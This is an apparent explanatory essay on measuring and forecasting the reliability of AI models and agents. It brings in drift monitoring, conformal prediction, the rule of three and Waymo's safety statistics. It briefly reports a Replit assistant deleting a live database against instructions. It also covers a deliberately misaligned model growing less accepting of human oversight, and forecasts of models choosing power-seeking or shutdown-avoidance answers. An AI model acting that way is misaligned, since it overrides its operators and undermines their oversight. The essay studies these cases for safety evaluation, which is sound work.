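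Monitoring the outputs has similar limits. The hospitals could see at once that the share of patients with sepsis alerts had more than doubled, but not whether the alerts had become less accurate.

To measure accuracy, the operator has to wait for the true outcomes. A hospital may know within days whether a patient had sepsis. A cardholder may take weeks to notice a fraudulent payment, and a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Someone who gets wrong information from a chatbot may never report it. The operator can pay experts to label a sample of cases sooner, but the sample may have to be large.

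Suppose a model's error rate was 2% last quarter and is 3% now. To detect a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the operator needs about this many labelled cases in each period:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real (the power). For a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%, *n* is about 3,800 cases in each period. A hospital whose experts can label 50 cases a day would need about 11 weeks to label each sample. If the model handles 1,000 cases a day, it would make about 760 extra errors while the experts labelled the second sample. For a rise from 0.02% to 0.03%, the operator would need about 392,000 cases in each period. If errors come in groups, as in Waymo's closed freeway lanes, the operator needs even more cases.

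Another problem is that frequent checks produce more false alarms. If weekly checks are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. Lowering the weekly chance to 0.1% brings the yearly chance down to about 5%, but raises the number of cases needed per period from 3,800 to about 8,300. Pan and colleagues recommend sequential monitoring, which uses statistical methods designed for repeated checks. These methods help manage the trade-off between false alarms and slow detection, but can't remove it.

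### Comparing versions side by side

Supplier updates are easier to test than changes in the world, because the operator can run both versions on the same cases as long as the old one is still available. Suppose the new version gets 1.5% of cases newly wrong and 0.5% newly right, so that errors rise from 2% to 3%. Running both versions on about 1,600 cases is enough to detect that increase at the same significance level and power. The four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study made a similar comparison. They kept Epic's first version running silently and found that the second did better at every site.

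An operator also needs to know how much an unchanged model's answers vary. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) proposes a "null test", which compares two samples of answers from the same model. A difference between versions means little unless it is larger than the variation found in this test.

Kaplan also wants anyone who reports "no change" to state how large a change the test could have missed. Suppose a model gets 2% of 500 cases wrong before an update and 2% of another 500 wrong afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 1.7 percentage points on either side of zero, so the true error rate could have nearly doubled.

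In Kaplan's main experiment, the choice of settings mattered as much as the number of cases. He trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, then asked it about unrelated topics such as accepting human oversight. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers showed no change even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. The change was concentrated in a few topics, so a single score across all of them would also have hidden it. Kaplan caused the change deliberately and used only two small models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial chatbots. But suppliers change how much their models reason, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, so customers should test with the settings they will use.

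An operator who finds that a model has got worse can retrain it on recent cases. Vela and colleagues point out that this needs a steady supply of true outcomes, and that a retrained model can lose abilities. Hospitals and other high-risk users have often avoided automatic retraining for this reason, and regulators may have to approve a changed model before anyone uses it. Keeping the old model avoids new errors from an update, but that model may get worse still as the world changes. An operator can reduce both risks by running the retrained model alongside the old one on current cases, and switching only when the new one does better on the cases that matter most.

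## Can the cases that will fail be picked out beforehand?

Operators can often tell which kinds of cases a model is likely to get wrong. Predicting failure on a particular case is much harder, partly because two models that look identical in testing can fail on different cases.

### Same test score, different failures

A model is underspecified when its training data and tests leave open how it should behave on other inputs. Similarly, the equation *x* + *y* = 10 leaves open the value of *x* − *y*, which is 0 for the solution (5, 5) and 8 for (9, 1). Training can produce many models that fit the data equally well, and an arbitrary detail such as the random seed (a number that sets the starting parameters or the order of the examples) determines which one the developer gets.

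D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compared 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of them, the copies averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If these scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst were about ten points apart. A copy's score on ordinary photographs barely helped predict its score on pixelated ones.

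Most of the fall from 76% to 20% was common to every copy, and a developer could have guessed that pixelation would hurt performance. Underspecification explains the differences between the copies, which nobody could have predicted from the standard test.

Later work found that seeds matter much less on familiar data. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times. The best and worst models differed by 1.4 points on the test images, almost entirely by chance. When he split the test images into halves, the models in the top quarter on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. A developer who retrains until the test score looks good therefore gains almost nothing on similar images. When the test images came from a different source than the training images, the differences between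 models were real.

For language models the evidence is mixed. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated the training of small open models 45 times and found that it went much the same way with every seed, apart from a few outliers. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) found large differences in an artificial setting. They trained 278 tiny language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then taught each model to work out angles between lines joining cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside. On questions that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models' final pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other.

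Yang and Park also tried to pick the good models in advance. Only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that later did well on mixed questions. A simple measurement of the models' internal signals did better, but its top tenth still included only seven of the 15. Retraining a leading commercial model many times would be very expensive, so it is hard to know how much its behaviour depends on the seed.

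### Using disagreement as a warning

Underspecification can also help an operator find doubtful cases. Suppose the bank trains ten equally accurate versions of its fraud model, and four of them block the nurse's payment while six let it through. Whether her payment goes through then depends on chance differences in training, which is a good reason to ask a person to decide. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) recommend this method in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* and want suppliers to tell customers which cases produce conflicting answers. The method works with any model that the supplier can afford to retrain.

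Comparing versions of a model misses the errors they share, and figures from D'Amour and colleagues give a rough estimate of how many there are. On ordinary photographs, two copies of ResNet-50 gave the same answer 84% of the time on average, but each was right 76% of the time. They must therefore have agreed on a wrong answer for at least 8% of the photographs, which is a third of each copy's errors.

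Agreement between copies is an even weaker sign of a correct answer when the data is unfamiliar. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, two copies agreed 49% of the time, but each was right only 26% of the time. The two copies therefore gave the same wrong answer on at least 23% of the photographs, which is nearly half of those they agreed on.

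### Failures on easy questions

The hardest thing an AI system can do is a poor guide to how far to trust it, although people usually judge each other this way. An accountant who can handle a merger can presumably add up a restaurant bill. But *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) reports that the same kind of models that have helped produce computer-checked proofs of famous conjectures can fail to count the coffee mugs without steam in a picture.

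Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 simple prompts in 136 families. Each family has one original prompt and three variants with small changes, such as new names or a different layout. They gave each of 18 models every prompt six times.

They report two families of scores. For *k* attempts, pass@*k* is the chance that at least one attempt is right, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them are. If a model got *c* of its *n* attempts right, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, then

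pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

With six attempts and *k* = 4, the two scores separate quickly:

| Right answers out of 6 | One attempt right | At least one of 4 right (pass@4) | All 4 right (pass^4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |

A researcher looking for a new proof can use pass@*k*, because one success is enough. A company that processes invoices without supervision needs pass^*k*.

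The strictest score, family pass^4, multiplies the pass^4 scores of the four prompts in a family. It estimates the chance that a model gets all 16 attempts right, four on each prompt. One mistake in six attempts on one prompt cuts a family's score from 100% to 33%.

| Model | One attempt right | All 4 right on a prompt | All 16 right in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
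| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models average 85.8% on the family score. In nearly every family, each leading model got at least one attempt right, so the models rarely lacked the ability altogether.

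These figures are not failure rates for everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it in four attempts, and they selected the variants in a similar way. They also kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved its original prompt. Even so, people answered only 90.8% of the remaining original prompts correctly, and 12 of the 18 models had a higher single-attempt accuracy than that across all the prompts. Nobody tested people on the family score, but a person with 90.8% accuracy and independent errors would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time.

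### Which easy questions fail

The type of question helps predict which cases will fail. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, often the position, direction or number of objects. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 83% on the family measure for mathematical and rule-following tasks but 62% for vision. More reasoning helped mainly with text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family score on mathematical tasks from 55% to 98%, but its vision score only from 67% to 70%. An operator therefore has more reason to trust such a model with arithmetic than with counting boxes in a photograph.

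Human intuition about difficulty is a poor guide to which cases will fail. The kinds of question people found hardest tended to be easier for the models, and vice versa. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Prompts that all four people solved were no easier for the models than prompts that one person missed.

Success on one prompt is also weak evidence that a model will succeed on near-copies of it. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family of four prompts, it usually failed on only one and got the other three right every time. A customer could therefore get right answers to three versions of a question and a wrong answer to the fourth.

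Other models' failures are more informative. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with only 11 wrong answers on the other three prompts combined. Kelly and colleagues had checked that the variant was clear and its answer correct. Something about it is hard for models in general, but people found this out only by testing models on it.

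### Four ways to measure an agent

Agents need broader measures of reliability because they take actions as well as answer questions. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. For a task with success rate *p*, their consistency score is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

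Under this formula, a more capable agent can get a lower consistency score. If an old agent fails a task in all five runs and a new one succeeds in three, the new agent is clearly more capable, but the consistency score for that task falls from 1 to 0.04. A model that is just becoming able to do a task will often be inconsistent at it, which may be one reason consistency has lagged behind accuracy.

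Robustness is accuracy under altered conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Rabanser and colleagues made software tools fail at random, changed data formats, and reworded instructions without changing their meaning. Most agents handled the faults and new formats well, but many did noticeably worse when the wording changed.

Predictability measures how well an agent's confidence indicates whether it will succeed. The score is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose two agents each succeed on 70% of tasks. One reports 70% confidence every time, which is perfectly calibrated but scores only 0.79 because it doesn't distinguish successes from failures. The other reports 95% when it will succeed and 30% when it will fail, and scores 0.97.

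Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose a lot. Reliability improved moderately on simulated customer service and very little on GAIA, a set of 165 research and office tasks. Calibration improved, but on GAIA models did not get better at ranking likely successes above likely failures, and some of the newest models were worse at it.

The newest of those models are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and later ones may be better. On Humanity's First Exam, the family score rose from 50% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 74% for Fable 5.2, and from 83% for GPT-6 Astra to 92% for GPT-6.2 Astra. But each prompt in the exam needs only a single answer, while agents have to get many steps right in a row.

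### Errors over many steps

If an agent completes each step with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes all *N* steps with probability *p*^*N*. At 99% per step, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is ln *s*/ln *p*. For an even chance of success, that is about 69 steps at 99% per step and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) draws the optimistic conclusion that a gain in accuracy that looks tiny on a short test can make much longer tasks possible.

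Real steps are not independent, and this can greatly change how many tasks succeed. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks of 100 steps each and gets 100 steps wrong in total, so its accuracy per step is 99%. If all the errors are in one task, the other 99 succeed, but if every task has one error, they all fail. If errors were independent, about 37 tasks would succeed on average.

Humanity's First Exam shows that GPT-6.2 Astra's errors cluster on a few prompts. The model is 97.8% accurate, so if its errors were independent, it would get all 16 attempts right 70% of the time. Its actual family score is 92.4%, because it fails repeatedly on those few prompts and almost never on the rest.

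Errors also cluster because one can cause the next. An agent chooses each step using a record of its earlier ones, so a wrong figure at step 5 can mislead it at step 50. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave models the necessary knowledge and a correct plan, then put mistakes into the record of earlier steps. The models' later accuracy fell. In a separate set of 2,518 recorded runs, agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely detected their own errors. Harder tasks may explain some of the failures in those runs, but they don't explain the drop in the experiment, where the researchers inserted the mistakes themselves.

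Agents are more likely to complete long tasks if they can recover from errors. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs nine errors out of ten before they do lasting damage. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the chance of completing 100 steps without one rises from 37% to 90%.

An agent can repair more of its mistakes when it has something to check its work against. A programming agent, for example, can run its code to see whether it works. Models are worse at finding errors just by thinking again. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, an early model with an initial accuracy of 66%, corrected 27% of its errors without outside help, while a model with 94% accuracy corrected only 17%. Perhaps the stronger model's remaining errors were harder to spot. Repairing 17% of errors would raise the chance of completing the 100 steps only to 43%. Current models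 may do better, but no agent can repair an irreversible step, such as a payment to a thief.

Designers can also divide a task into very small steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this and corrected errors along the way. Without correction, even an accuracy of 99.9999% per step would give only a 37% chance of completing a million steps. But if each step runs in complete isolation, later steps can't detect and undo an earlier mistake, as *LEAD* (2026) points out.

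The formula *p*^*N* is therefore a baseline, and an operator should measure success on whole tasks instead of relying on it. Pan and colleagues similarly advise engineers not to multiply the success rates of separate agents in a system without evidence that the agents fail independently. Agents that run the same model often fail together.

### Handing over doubtful cases

The most common way to act on a forecast of failure is to set a confidence threshold. The model decides the cases above it, and a person decides the rest. Suppose the bank's model gets 100 of 10,000 payments wrong, an error rate of 1%, and the bank sends the 500 decisions with the lowest confidence to its staff. If those 500 include 70 of the errors, the model's error rate on the other 9,500 payments is about 0.3%. If the model's confidence has no connection with its errors, the 500 will include only about five of them,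 and the error rate on the rest will still be about 1%.

Handover depends on how well confidence scores rank the cases. It still works if every score is too high, as long as wrong decisions tend to score lower than right ones. Rabanser and colleagues' results suggest that handover is more promising for structured work such as customer service than for open-ended research, where confidence separated success from failure less well.

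The wording of an answer usually gives little warning that it is wrong. On Humanity's First Exam, 39% of the wrong answers from Anthropic's models included expressions of doubt or alternative answers, compared with 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not count how often correct answers included them, so a hedge may not be a reliable sign of error either. An operator will generally do better to ask for a separate confidence figure and test it on past cases.

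A model's confidence scores can become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, when an operator needs them most. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, using different random seeds in the last stage of training. They tested the copies on photographs from four types of camera that appeared in the training data and one that did not. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that bought the new camera and kept its old threshold could have sent doctors too many patients with one copy and too few with the other, and it could not have predicted which from its earlier tests.

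### Conformal prediction

A statistical method called conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a guarantee. The bank might use it like this:

1. It takes 999 past payments that the model was not trained on and whose outcomes it knows. For each payment, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
2. It sorts the scores and takes the 950th smallest as a cut-off.
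3. For a new payment, it calculates the score that each possible answer, "honest" or "fraud", would have if it were true. It keeps every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.
4. If exactly one answer remains, the bank acts on it. If both or neither remain, a person decides.

If the new payment is like the old ones, the true answer will be among those kept at least 95% of the time. The true answer's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and in at least 950 of them it is no higher than the cut-off. This holds however bad the model is, but a poor model will leave more payments for people to decide.

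Here, "like the old ones" means that the 1,000 payments must be exchangeable, so that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Payments drawn at random from an unchanging source meet this condition, but it fails if thieves change their habits partway through. Pan and colleagues point out that it also fails for many streams of data in which each case depends on earlier ones.

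The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. If only 1% of payments are fraudulent, the method can miss every fraud and still keep the true answer 99% of the time. The bank could avoid this by using only past frauds to set a separate cut-off for fraud. For a 95% guarantee, it would need at least 19 of them, but 999 typical payments contain only about ten.

Covariate shift can break the guarantee too. If the method keeps the true answer for 97% of domestic payments and 77% of foreign ones, the average falls from 95% to 89% when foreign payments grow from 10% to 40% of the total. If the bank knows how the mix has changed, it can correct for this by giving past foreign payments more weight. It can't do the same for a new kind of fraud, because it has no past examples to weight.

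### Forecasting one question at a time

Other methods estimate how likely a model is to answer a particular question correctly. Item response theory, which examiners developed to compare questions in human tests, assigns each question a difficulty *b* and each model an ability *θ*. In a common version, the probability of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))), where *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With *a* = 2, a model whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit below has a 12% chance.

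Kelly and colleagues fitted such a formula to 84,864 answers and used it to choose 112 of their prompts for publication. This public sample ranks models almost exactly as the full set does (a rank correlation of 0.97). That is good evidence that a small sample is enough to compare models overall, but it doesn't show how well the formula predicts single answers. A single number for ability also describes uneven models badly. A model that is excellent at arithmetic but poor at counting objects needs at least two numbers. And the formula can't give a difficulty for a question that nobody has tried on any model.

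Signals from inside a model might help predict which new questions it will get wrong. Nguyen and colleagues' small program used such signals to decide when language models should abstain, and its decisions were better than the models' own. But such a program is itself a learned model, so it may also do worse on questions unlike those in its training data.

Forecasts of whether an agent will fail can look more accurate than they are. Researchers often score a forecast by how well it separates successful runs from failed ones across many different tasks, so a forecast can score well simply by recognising hard tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares runs of the same task and reports that forecasts made early in a run are hardly better than chance. A manager could use such forecasts to decide which tasks to give an agent, but not which runs to stop.

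### How bad the worst error will be

Even an operator who knows the error rate exactly may not know how much harm the errors will do. Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, and warn that severity is often heavy-tailed for agents, meaning that most failures are harmless but a few are severe enough to account for much of the total damage.

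Suppose two models each make 10,000 errors, and every error costs at least $10. The chance that an error costs more than *x* dollars is (10/*x*)^3 for the first model and (10/*x*)^1.1 for the second, which has the heavier tail. Their median errors cost similar amounts, about $13 and $19. But on average, one error in 10,000 costs more than about $215 for the first model and more than about $43,000 for the second. An auditor who examined 100 of the second model's errors would have a 99% chance of seeing none above $43,000.

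Multiplying probability by average severity can hide the same difference. Rabanser and colleagues give a minor violation a weight of 0.25 and a severe one a weight of 1, and calculate safety as 1 minus the violation rate times the average weight. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits severe ones in 1%. An office could tolerate an agent that sometimes puts files in the wrong folder, but probably not one that sometimes deletes them. Rabanser and colleagues mention a case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite being told not to.

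An operator can often judge the stakes of a case more easily than the chance of an error. The bank knows the size of each payment before the model decides, so it can set its threshold by expected loss. If a review costs $5, the bank should ask for one whenever the chance of an error times the resulting loss is more than $5. A $4 coffee never needs a review. A $50,000 house deposit needs one even if the model is 99.9% confident, because the expected loss is $50. However, the rule works only as well as the bank estimates the loss. The nurse's petrol may cost $40, but if the bank blocks her card at 3 a.m., she may have no way to get home.

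## How much testing shows that failure is rare?

To decide which payments need a review, the bank has to estimate how likely an error is. It can do this for common errors by counting them, but for an error it has never seen, it knows only how many trials have passed without one. That record limits how high the failure rate can be, but less tightly than most people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that makes this chance less than 5%. The largest value they can't reject satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

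By the rule of three, after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be 1%. To show a rate below one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials if none fail, and more if any do.

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Trials needed to show less than one in a million |
|---|---|---|
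| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 7.8 million |

The bank's model makes three million decisions in three days, but somebody also has to find out whether each one was right. If an expert needs five minutes to check a chatbot's answer, checking three million answers takes 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 125 people.

A record without failures is also weak evidence that a system will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. For this observer, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. The same formula implies that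 to be 95% sure of no failures in the next million trials, the observer must first see 19 million trials without one.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem long before machine learning was used in dangerous machinery. Critical aircraft systems are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

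In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for such rates. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. On average, it would take more than a million years of testing to see the first failure with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

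Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't shorten the testing time needed by enough. Butler and Finelli took six programs from an earlier experiment, in which the failure rate had fallen as programmers removed faults, and assumed that the trend would continue. On that assumption, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fix takes longer to find and improves the program less. In one military system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures the ratio had risen to 70.

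Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. They consider this unrealistic for flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second. It is more realistic for many learned models. For example, a lender may receive a few hundred applications a day, and a computer can run the lender's model on far more than that in a minute.

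Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier paper after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so computing time is no longer the main obstacle. The main doubts are now whether the simulation is faithful and whether the judge of right and wrong answers is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini also reject a common reading of their earlier paper, that no one can ever show a failure rate below one in 10,000 or 100,000. The limit depends on the system, the kinds of evidence available and how much somebody will pay to collect that evidence.

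### Miles needed and miles driven

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same statistics to driverless cars. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock used the rule of three to calculate that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

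That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. If the cars caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement would need 11 billion miles, which would take the 100 cars about 500 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries would need only 161 million miles.

Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026. That is well past the requirement for injuries, and Waymo's measured reduction is much larger than 20%, so the comparison of injury rates is now statistically sound. Death rates are harder to compare. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) gives the national rate for 2024 as 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, 250 million miles without a death would be enough, but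 a single death would raise the requirement to 395 million. Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not show whether those miles were free of deaths.

The estimate of 11 billion miles could also be too pessimistic, because large improvements are easier to detect than small ones. If Waymo's cars cause 80% fewer deaths than the national rate, about 525 million miles should be enough to show it, roughly twice what they have driven. But a fair comparison would need a death rate for city streets, since the national rate includes freeways and country roads.

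Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion was that a company could not show by test driving that its cars were safe before releasing them, at least for deaths and injuries. That conclusion still holds, because Waymo's evidence comes from running driverless cars among the public. Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, accept that when a new safety technology first reaches the road, people can judge it only by its tests, since its record on the road comes later.

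### Trials that resemble use

Any figure from the rule of three is valid only if the trials resemble the cases the system will meet. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that even for a modest target, such as one failure in 1,000, the tester must draw cases at random from an accurate picture of how the system will be used, reproduce its surroundings faithfully and judge every result correctly.

Suppose a hospital's chatbot answers three million test questions without an error, and one in 10,000 of them is about children's doses. The upper bound on its overall error rate is one in a million. But only 300 questions were about children's doses, so the error rate on those could still be as high as 1%. If the hospital opens a children's ward and such questions rise to one in 100, the overall error rate could be one in 10,000, which is 100 times the bound the test gave for the old mix of questions.

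Near-copies of a question provide less evidence than new questions. If the three million questions are 3,000 questions in 1,000 wordings each, and the chatbot gets all the wordings of a question right or all of them wrong, the hospital has run only 3,000 independent trials, and the bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000.

Mistakes in judging the results matter just as much. If the reviewers notice only half of the wrong answers, a clean record supports a bound of 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*. If they notice one in ten, the bound is 30/*n*. If they hold a false belief that the chatbot repeats, they will never catch that error, however many questions they check.

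### Old evidence after an update

The rule of three also assumes that the system stays the same. Strictly speaking, a retrained model is a different system, so trials of the old model don't count towards *n*.

Even a small improvement can be reason enough to discard three million clean trials. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the system. To be as confident as before, the developer needs strong grounds to believe that the change did no harm. Engineers of conventional systems can sometimes get them by isolating the changed part and showing that nothing else depends on it. Retraining changes many parameters at once, so developers can rarely make this argument for a learned model.

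Some of the old evidence can still be useful, because much of the work of testing is judging the answers. Suppose a model labels railway signals as red or green, and inspectors have confirmed that its answers were correct on three million images. The developer can run the new version on the same images and compare the answers. Any answer that differs is a new error, and if none differ, the new version has also passed three million trials without inspectors having to check the images again.

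This works only if the developer did not use those images to train or choose the new version, and if they still resemble the signals that trains pass today. It works less well for a chatbot, because an update rewords nearly every answer and somebody has to judge the new wording. It also works less well for a car or an agent, whose actions change what happens next. A recording of the old version's drive can't show where the new version would have gone, so the developer needs a simulation and evidence that it is accurate.

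Developers may also argue that because earlier updates went well, this one probably will too. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this: if *n* out of *n* similar projects have succeeded and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten good updates in a row give a 92% chance, and it takes 98 to reach 99%. Even these figures depend on the next update being like the earlier ones, which is doubtful if it adds a new ability. Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

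To justify applying old test results to a changed system, developers would need to rerun the old trials and run new ones on current inputs, with extra trials wherever the change was meant to have an effect. The old results can then count as evidence, but a claim that the system fails only once in a million trials still requires millions of relevant trials.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

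A yes-or-no test result leaves out how close the model came to failing. A language model might refuse a dangerous request in a test and comply on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how close each prompt comes to producing bad behaviour, and use the riskiest prompts in a small test to predict how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger deployment.

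They call the chance that a prompt produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. One can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same prompt, or more cheaply by reading off the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful text. The method then works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of every prompt in the test and keep the ten highest.
2. Convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln *p*).
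3. Plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is (one in 100, one in 1,000 and so on), and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to one in *n*, where *n* is the number of prompts expected in use.

Suppose that, on the line, the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 0.01% and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 0.1%. Then −ln *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Because the line is straight, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts reduces the remaining value by another quarter. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 2%. From 1,000 prompts without a failure, the rule of three would let us conclude only that up to 0.3% of prompts might fail, or 300 in 100,000.

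Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic models from 2024. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance so they could compare the forecasts with the actual results. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

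They also varied the developer's instructions to a model and forecast how often it would answer multiple-choice questions with options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. When no instruction in the test had made the model favour the bad option, the forecast of that option's highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average, which is accurate enough for a warning but not for a guarantee.

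The largest simulated deployment was 1,000 times the size of the test, while popular chatbots receive billions of prompts. The researchers expect the trend to continue at that scale, but checking this would cost too much. The forecast is based on ten prompts, so a different sample can change it noticeably. It also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which won't be true of attackers who learn from their failed attempts. A developer has to name a behaviour before measuring its probability, so the method can't warn of a kind of failure nobody has thought of.

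### Starting from more than ignorance

Butler and Finelli's million years apply to a tester who knows nothing else about the system. Aircraft can still be certified because engineers also examine how the software was designed and built. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method called conservative Bayesian inference for combining this evidence with test results. If examining the design makes engineers 95% confident that a system contains no faults, then after *n* hours without failure they can expect another 10*n*.

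After *n* clean hours, an observer who started out knowing nothing has a 1/11 chance, or about 9%, of seeing another 10*n*. For an observer who started out 95% confident that there were no faults, the chance is at least 96%, whatever the failure rate of any fault that exists. But this observer was already at least 95% sure of a clean run before the test began. Nearly all of the final confidence comes from examining the design, and the test adds about one percentage point.

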